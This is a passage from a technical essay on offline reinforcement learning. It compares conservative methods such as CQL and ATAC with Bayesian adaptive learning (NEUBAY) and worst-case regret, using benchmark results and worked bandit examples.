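Unlike CQL's penalty, this one compares visit frequencies.

The constants are again large. With values up to 100, a million combinations of function and policy, and $\delta = 0.05$, the prescribed $\epsilon$ is about 23 after a million transitions. Even for a fully covered policy, the guarantee still allows an error of about 480 in the return.

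Searching over all policies and consistent functions is also intractable in general. Xie and colleagues' practical algorithm replaces the limit on the Bellman error with a penalty weighted by $\lambda$ and minimises $f(s_0,\pi) + \lambda\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f,\pi)$. Its guaranteed error shrinks like $n^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes 32 times as much data instead of four times. *OPRIDE* (2026), which learns from human preferences over recorded behaviour, uses this method as its underlying offline algorithm.

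### Pessimism relative to the behaviour policy

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change the term that the critic minimises. Their method, ATAC, is a game in which the policy moves first and the critic then chooses the function $f$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\right] + \lambda\,\mathcal{E}(f,\pi).$$

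The policy is chosen to maximise the first term, taking into account the critic's response to it. That term is CQL's penalty with $\mu = \pi$, and dividing the CQL objective by $\alpha$ shows that $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/(2\alpha)$. CQL and ATAC have the same objective in a problem with one state, one step and a table of unrestricted values. With more steps they differ, because CQL computes its targets from the previous estimate, while ATAC's critic uses the same $f$ on both sides of the Bellman equation. ATAC also bounds its functions.

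ATAC's loss is closely related to Xie and colleagues' priced version. If the data follows the discounted visit frequencies of $\beta$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\right] = (1-\gamma)\left(f(s_0,\pi) - J(\beta)\right) - \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[f - \mathcal{T}^{\pi}f\right].$$

For a function with no Bellman error, the two criteria differ only by a scale factor and a constant. The difference matters when $\lambda$ is small. At $\lambda = 0$, the critic in Xie and colleagues' version can give every policy the lowest possible value, so all policies tie. ATAC's critic is instead trained to find any function that separates the policy's actions from the recorded ones, so the policy's best response is to imitate the data.

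This is why ATAC delivers the second claim for every $\lambda \ge 0$. The difference in return between two policies satisfies

$$(1-\gamma)\left(J(\pi) - J(\beta)\right) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[Q^{\pi}(s,\pi) - Q^{\pi}(s,a)\right].$$

The critic can choose the true $Q^\pi$, which has no Bellman error, so its minimum is at most this difference. When $\pi = \beta$, the first term is zero for every $f$. The policy that maximises the critic's minimum therefore scores at least zero, and its return is at least as high as that of $\beta$. The argument requires the function class to contain every policy's Q-function and the policy class to contain $\beta$, but it doesn't require Bellman completeness. Using $N$ transitions adds a sampling error, which disappears as $N$ grows if $\lambda$ grows more slowly than $N$.

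The third claim requires completeness, coverage and a $\lambda$ of order $N^{2/3}$. In CQL's terms, $\alpha$ must be a hundred times smaller when the dataset is a thousand times larger. The error then shrinks like $N^{-1/3}$. Neither method addresses the fourth claim, because both assume that the environment stays the same.

Cheng and colleagues compared ATAC's scores on standard benchmarks with published CQL scores and with those of their own neural version of Xie and colleagues' algorithm. Higher scores are better, and the scores in the last two columns are medians over ten runs.

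| Data | Behaviour policy | CQL | Xie and colleagues' algorithm | ATAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, mixture | 14.8 | 32.6 | 89.8 | 92.5 |
| One-legged robot, mediocre and expert | 64.7 | 111.0 | 46.5 | 111.9 |
| Running robot, random actions | −0.1 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Robotic hand with pen, human data | 207.8 | 37.5 | 61.7 | 53.1 |

Cheng and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for each dataset by testing policies in the simulator, which an offline learner could not do. In a separate test on one of the datasets, ATAC beat the behaviour policy for values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 10. On the pen task, every method did far worse than the human demonstrators. The researchers suspect that the policy class could not represent the demonstrators' behaviour, which would mean that the guarantee's assumptions failed.

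Users can rarely check such assumptions. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, makes this point about Bellman completeness and describes offline learning with a misspecified function class as poorly understood. He suggests fitting value functions and checking whether the Bellman error on held-out data grows with the horizon. Chen and colleagues say it is an open question, even for finite tables, whether methods that learn values without a model of the environment can be statistically optimal at every sample size while still using less memory than methods that learn a model.

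## Is the worst case the right thing to optimise?

CQL's guarantees depend on thresholds and constants that users can rarely check, so the practical argument for conservatism relies on experiments. But good scores alone do not explain why a method works. A penalty can raise returns by stopping value estimates from exploding or by keeping the policy close to good recorded behaviour, even if optimising for the worst case over environments or rewards does not contribute to the gain.

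### The 2020 results

Kumar and colleagues tested CQL($\mathcal{H}$) on D4RL, a collection of datasets from simulated robots, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. They compared it with five earlier methods: soft actor-critic, plain imitation of the data, and three methods that keep the policy near the recorded actions. The scores below are averages over four training runs.

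| Data | Best earlier method | CQL($\mathcal{H}$) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, mediocre policy | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| One-legged robot, mediocre policy | 47.6 | 58.0 |
| Running robot, random and expert | 53.0 | 92.5 |
| One-legged robot, random and expert | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Two-legged robot, random and expert | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| Ant in a medium maze | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| Ant in a large maze | 0.0 | 15.8 |

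CQL roughly matched earlier methods on data from a single policy, but did far better on most mixtures of policies and in the larger mazes, where the ant has to combine parts of different recorded routes. One published comparison looks unreliable because all five earlier methods have identical scores on two different datasets for the two-legged robot, which suggests a copying error.

The Atari results suggest that CQL's advantage depends on how scarce the data is. With 1 per cent of the recorded frames, CQL scored 61.1 on Breakout, and the better of two competing methods scored 11.0. With 10 per cent, the Breakout scores were 269.3 and 151.2, but CQL scored below a competing method on two of the five games.

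The errors in predicted return suggest that CQL does better simply because it avoids huge overestimates. On the three one-legged-robot datasets discussed earlier, CQL's predictions were only moderately too low. Taking the lower of two Q-functions, a common safeguard, gave predictions that were too high by between 3.7 million and 26 trillion. Such values give a policy almost no useful guidance, so any method that keeps them within a sensible range should do much better. The experiment supports controlling overestimation, which is a weaker aim than maximising a worst-case return.

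CQL is no longer near the top of these benchmarks. In a comparison that Ni and colleagues published in 2026, it averages 61.6 on twelve D4RL datasets for walking and running robots. VIPO has the highest average, 83.6. It is a conservative method that trains its model of the environment to predict values consistent with the data. Five other conservative methods average between 79 and 82. The published scores come from training runs of different lengths, so small differences between them mean little.

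### Experiments with an explicit adversary

The FrozenLake simulations of Panaganti and colleagues test DRO more directly, because their learner computes a worst case over transition probabilities. With partial coverage, it needed far less data than planning with the estimated transitions alone. With full coverage, where every state-action pair had the same number of samples, it needed more data than this ordinary planning to find the best policy, although it beat two methods that subtract penalties from the reward.

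The size of the uncertainty set helps to explain the slower learning. At 95 per cent confidence, the total variation radius for this problem is $4/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, capped at 1. Reducing the radius to 0.1 takes 1,600 observations of a state-action pair, or about 100,000 for all 64 pairs. When the data already covers every pair, this caution slows learning and has little benefit.

A simple preference for common actions could also explain the partial-coverage result. Half the recorded actions came from the best policy and half were random, so the best action made up 62.5 per cent of the data in each state and every other action 12.5 per cent. A learner that ignored rewards and copied the most frequent action would also have found the best policy wherever it had enough data. Panaganti's team did not include such a learner in the comparison, so their experiment shows that the robust method works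 in this setting, but not that the simpler method would fail.

RAMBO, a method by Rigter and colleagues, applies the adversarial idea to neural networks. It first fits a model of the environment to the recorded transitions. Training then alternates between improving the policy on short simulated rollouts and changing the model to lower that policy's value. The model's loss also includes a term for predicting the recorded transitions, which limits how much the adversarial updates can change the model.

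RAMBO averages 68.9 on the twelve D4RL datasets in the 2026 comparison, above CQL but slightly below the 70.3 of a tuned version of MOPO, which keeps its models fixed and subtracts an uncertainty penalty. RAMBO has the highest score of any method on replay data for the running robot, 77.6, but averages only 11.2 in the ant mazes. An explicit adversary can therefore produce good policies, but these scores are no evidence that it generally works better than a penalty.

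### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Anqi Li and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that on many benchmark datasets, offline methods often learn policies that perform well under the true reward even when the recorded rewards are replaced with zeros or reversed in sign. This is hard to explain as the result of maximising any estimate of return, whether average or worst-case.

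"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" reports that offline RL can learn good policies from wrong rewards, and attributes this to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. A pessimistic learner gives low values to actions and states outside the dataset, so it learns to stay inside the dataset for as long as possible. Suppose some recorded episodes end after 100 steps because the robot falls, and others continue for 1,000 steps because it walks well. A policy that imitates the good walks can stay among recorded states ten times as long. If the learner treats the end of the recorded data as the worst outcome, it will learn to walk even when every reward is zero.

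This may also account for part of CQL's success on mixtures of random and expert data. Episodes with the one-legged and two-legged robots end when the robot falls, which soon happens under a random policy. Episodes with the running robot don't end this way, and there CQL's lead over the best earlier method was much smaller. Other differences between the robots could produce the same pattern, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

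The view of CQL as protection against a set of reward functions does not explain these results either. Suppose CQL is trained on the reversed reward $-r$. By the condition derived earlier, the true reward $r$ belongs to CQL's reward set if, in each state, its average under the behaviour policy is at least its variance divided by $2\alpha$. With $\alpha = 5$, an average of 3 and a variance of 0.1, the condition holds easily. But this only guarantees that the policy's true return is at least its penalised return under $-r$, which is a large negative number when the true rewards are positive, so good performance has to come from the data and CQL's pull towards it.

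If a method succeeds on a benchmark dataset even when the rewards are reversed, its success there with the correct rewards is weak evidence that it uses them well.

### Averaging over plausible environments

A Bayesian learner does not choose the policy with the best worst case. It assigns probabilities to the environments that could have produced the data and maximises the average return over them:

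$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\,[J(\pi, M)].$$

Here $P(M \mid D)$ is the posterior, the probability of environment $M$ given the dataset $D$. The policy may depend on everything observed since the episode began, so it can try an action and adapt to the result without further training.

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) made this argument for offline learning in *Offline RL Policies Should Be Trained to Be Adaptive*. They treat the identity of the true environment as a hidden part of the state. The agent is then in a partially observable decision process, even if it can see every ordinary state variable, and good behaviour includes gathering information. The idea goes back to earlier work on Bayes-adaptive decision processes. According to Ni and colleagues, Ghosh and colleagues' practical algorithm still included conservatism, because it trained each Q-function on the lowest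 of several estimates. Ni's team designed NEUBAY to follow the Bayesian objective without that safeguard.

One experiment compares a conservative agent with a Bayesian one on a two-armed bandit, a problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions with unknown rewards. Arm 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. The dataset has 1,000 pulls of arm 0 and none of arm 1. Models trained on this data make similar predictions for arm 0 but widely different ones for arm 1, where the uncertainty is about ten times as high. The conservative agent always chooses arm 0 if its penalty for uncertainty is large enough. The Bayesian agent briefly tries arm 1 during each test episode of 100 pulls and keeps choosing it only if the rewards are high. It did slightly worse than the conservative agent when arm 1 was the worse arm and much better when arm 1 was clearly better.

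Suppose all payout probabilities for arm 1 are equally likely beforehand. The agent pulls arm 1 ten times, then keeps pulling it if it paid more than five times and otherwise returns to arm 0. This strategy has an expected total of about 60, compared with 50 for always choosing arm 0. It earns 45 if arm 1 never pays and 100 if arm 1 always pays. A learner that maximises the worst case never tries arm 1, because it compares 45 with 50.

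All of this gain comes from adaptation. An agent that had to commit to one arm for the whole episode would expect 50 from either, since the average payout probability of arm 1 is also 0.5. The gain also depends on mistakes being reversible. If the first pull of arm 1 carried a known risk above about 17 per cent of ending the episode with nothing, testing it would no longer be worthwhile on average. Because the data contains no pulls of arm 1, beliefs about it come entirely from the prior, or in practice from how differently the models happen to extrapolate to an arm they were not trained on.

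Ni and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient that is never larger for the Bayesian learner than for the robust one. To get the robust coefficient, they divide each plausible model's squared error on the policy's visits by its squared error on the data, and take the largest ratio. For the Bayesian coefficient, they average the two errors over the posterior before dividing. Suppose there are two plausible models, one with squared errors of 0.02 on the policy's visits and 0.01 on the data, and the other with 0.5 and 0. The second model makes the robust coefficient infinite, but if its posterior probability is 1 per cent, the Bayesian coefficient is only about 2.5.

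The paper's theorem on the advantage of the Bayesian policy is less convincing than the bandit experiment. The theorem's lower bound is positive only if the robust policy's coefficient exceeds the relevant Bayesian coefficients. In the pair of bandits used in the proof, the robust policy never pulls the uncertain arm, so its coefficient is 0 by the paper's definition, but the proof assumes it is at least 1. With the correct value, and a posterior that gives both bandits some weight, the lower bound is negative and establishes no advantage.

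### Why long simulated rollouts matter

Without a penalty, a learner in a larger problem needs some other protection against inflated values. NEUBAY relies on long simulated rollouts. From a recorded state, it simulates $H$ steps in a learned model and computes the target

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j \hat r_{j} + \gamma^H Q(\hat h_H, \hat a_H),$$

where $\hat r_j$ is a simulated reward, $\hat h_H$ is the history at the end of the rollout and $\hat a_H$ is the policy's next action. Only the last term uses the Q-function, which is the part most likely to be too high. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error in it keeps 95 per cent of its size after 5 steps, 53 per cent after 64 steps and less than 1 per cent after 512.

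The disadvantage is that errors in the model accumulate. NEUBAY trains an ensemble of 100 models, uses a single model throughout each rollout, and ends the rollout when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Layer normalisation, which rescales each network's internal features, also limits how far a prediction can move in one step, so the predicted state's distance from its starting point grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. Without layer normalisation, the largest errors exploded in 16 of 18 tests.

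Most earlier methods limit simulated rollouts to between 1 and 20 steps. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, NEUBAY's longest rollouts lasted between 256 and 1,000 steps. When the threshold for stopping a rollout was the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data instead of the maximum, rollouts lasted roughly 1 to 10 steps, and the average score on the twelve D4RL walking and running datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The Q-values were much too high in the failed runs.

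A method can thus control overestimation without optimising for the worst case. NEUBAY is still cautious in other ways. It does not rely on its models where they disagree strongly, and its targets use the lower value from two Q-functions chosen at random from a group of ten. The researchers report that replacing this group with a standard algorithm had only a secondary effect.

Pessimistic methods can also use long rollouts. ADM-v2, a 2026 method, simulates whole episodes, subtracts an uncertainty penalty, and performs well on the same kinds of benchmark. In its own tests, very long rollouts seemed to help most when the penalty was strong.

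### Results on 33 datasets

NEUBAY has the highest average score on 7 of the 33 datasets in the 2026 comparison, and its lead is statistically significant on 3 of them. The table shows averages for each group of tasks. The best conservative methods are VIPO for both groups of walking and running tasks, ReBRAC for the robotic hand and LEQ for the mazes. ReBRAC keeps the policy near the recorded actions, and LEQ trains on deliberately low value estimates.

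| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, D4RL | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running, NeoRL | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robotic hand | 6 | 21.1 | 35.2 |
| Ant mazes | 6 | 28.9 | 64.9 |

The maze comparison includes only methods that learn a model of the environment. NeoRL's datasets come from less random policies than D4RL's, so they cover fewer actions. Plain imitation averages 21.5 on the robotic hand, slightly more than NEUBAY.

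NEUBAY's average scores don't show how its results vary with the kind of data. It is among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets that Ni's team class as low-quality. They call its performance reasonable on 10 of the 11, although it scored zero on three robotic-hand datasets. It is among the best on 5 of the 7 medium-quality datasets with moderately broad coverage, but on only 3 of the remaining 15, where the recorded behaviour was fairly good but narrow.

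Some of the losses in this last group are large. On data from a mediocre policy for the one-legged robot, NEUBAY scored 54.2 and the best conservative method scored 110.8. In the two large mazes, NEUBAY scored 0.0 and 0.5, while LEQ scored about 59 and 60. On human demonstrations of pen handling, NEUBAY scored 20.8, imitation scored 71.0 and ReBRAC scored 103.2. When good behaviour is already in the data, staying close to it can matter more than exploring alternatives.

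A more controlled test adds an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and leaves everything else unchanged. On the D4RL walking and running tasks, a small or moderate penalty made almost no difference to the average score (79.8 and 80.4, against 80.1 without one), while the strongest reduced it to 57.4. The effect varied greatly between datasets. A suitable penalty raised the score on mediocre data from the one-legged robot from 54.2 to 105.8, but every penalty lowered the score in the mazes. The test slightly favours the version without a penalty, because the other settings had been chosen for that version.

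Adaptation, which produced the whole gain in the bandit, also helped on some tasks but not others. Removing the agent's memory lowered the average score from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL's walking and running tasks but raised it from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL's. In the four mazes where NEUBAY had some success, the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3 without memory. Memory may have a second use in the mazes, since the agent cannot see the goal's exact position.

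Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing the final policies in the true environment, and the methods they compare against were tuned the same way. An offline learner with only a dataset could not do this. In ordinary supervised learning, a developer can compare candidates on held-out data. Jiang and Xie explain that this is much harder for sequences of decisions, because the variance of the standard unbiased estimate of a policy's value can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The benchmark scores therefore show what each method can achieve with good tuning, and are a weaker guide to what a user with only a dataset would get.

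### Worst-case regret

The bandit also suggests a different use of the worst case. The regret of a policy in an environment is the difference between the best return that any policy could earn there and the return that this policy earns. One can minimise the largest regret instead of maximising the lowest return:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{M \in \mathcal{U}}\ \left\{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', M) - J(\pi, M)\right\}.$$

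Suppose two environments are plausible. A cautious policy earns 1 in both, and a bold policy earns 0.9 in the first and 10 in the second. A learner that maximises the worst-case return picks the cautious policy, because its worst return is 1 and the bold policy's is 0.9. A learner that minimises the largest regret picks the bold policy, because its largest regret is 0.1 and the cautious policy's is 9. Maximising the worst-case return bases the choice on the environment with the lowest returns, even if the policies perform almost equally well there.

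In the 100-pull bandit, always choosing arm 0 has a regret of 50 if arm 1 always pays. The rule that tests arm 1 ten times has a regret of at most 5. So minimising regret favours exploration here, without needing a probability for each environment.

Minimising worst-case regret does not always lead to bolder choices than maximising worst-case return, however. Suppose the agent must choose once between a recorded action that gives a reward of 0.5 and an untried action that could give anything from 0 to 1. It minimises worst-case regret by choosing each with equal probability. With three or more such untried actions, it does so by taking the recorded action with certainty. Only one of the untried actions might be good, and an agent that spread its probability among them would be too unlikely to pick it to justify giving up the recorded reward. An offline learner with many unrecorded actions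 and no chance to adapt may therefore stay with the data under either criterion.

A third option compares the policy with the behaviour policy instead of the best policy in each environment. In the two-environment example, if the recorded behaviour is the cautious policy, the bold policy could do worse by 0.1, so the learner stays with the cautious one. The priority is to avoid doing worse than current practice, which is close to the aim of ATAC.

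Xiao and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* that worst-case regret alone cannot justify pessimism. They study one-state problems and a family of rules that score each action by its average reward, either alone or with a margin added or subtracted. All of these rules are minimax-optimal, meaning that their largest regret over all problems is of the lowest possible order. Xiao and colleagues also prove that any rule that performs optimally in one environment has much larger regret in some other environment.

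The two-action example from the start, with 999 observations of action 1 and one of action 2, shows how this can happen. The table shows the largest expected regret over all possible values of action 2's true mean.

| Rule | Action 2 is worse | Action 2 is better |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Highest lower confidence bound | less than 0.001 | 1.65 |

The conservative rule almost never chooses a bad action after one lucky draw, but it often rejects a much better action. More observations of action 1 would not reduce either of the larger regrets, because the uncertainty about action 2 would remain.

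Xiao and colleagues justify pessimism with a weighted criterion that tolerates more regret when the data contain little information about the best action, since its value is then harder to estimate, and less regret when the data contain more. This matches the guarantee under single-policy coverage, which allows a learner to miss a good action that rarely appears in the data. The criterion suits a hospital whose past treatments were mostly sound. It is harder to defend when the records come from a poor policy and doctors rarely tried the best treatment.
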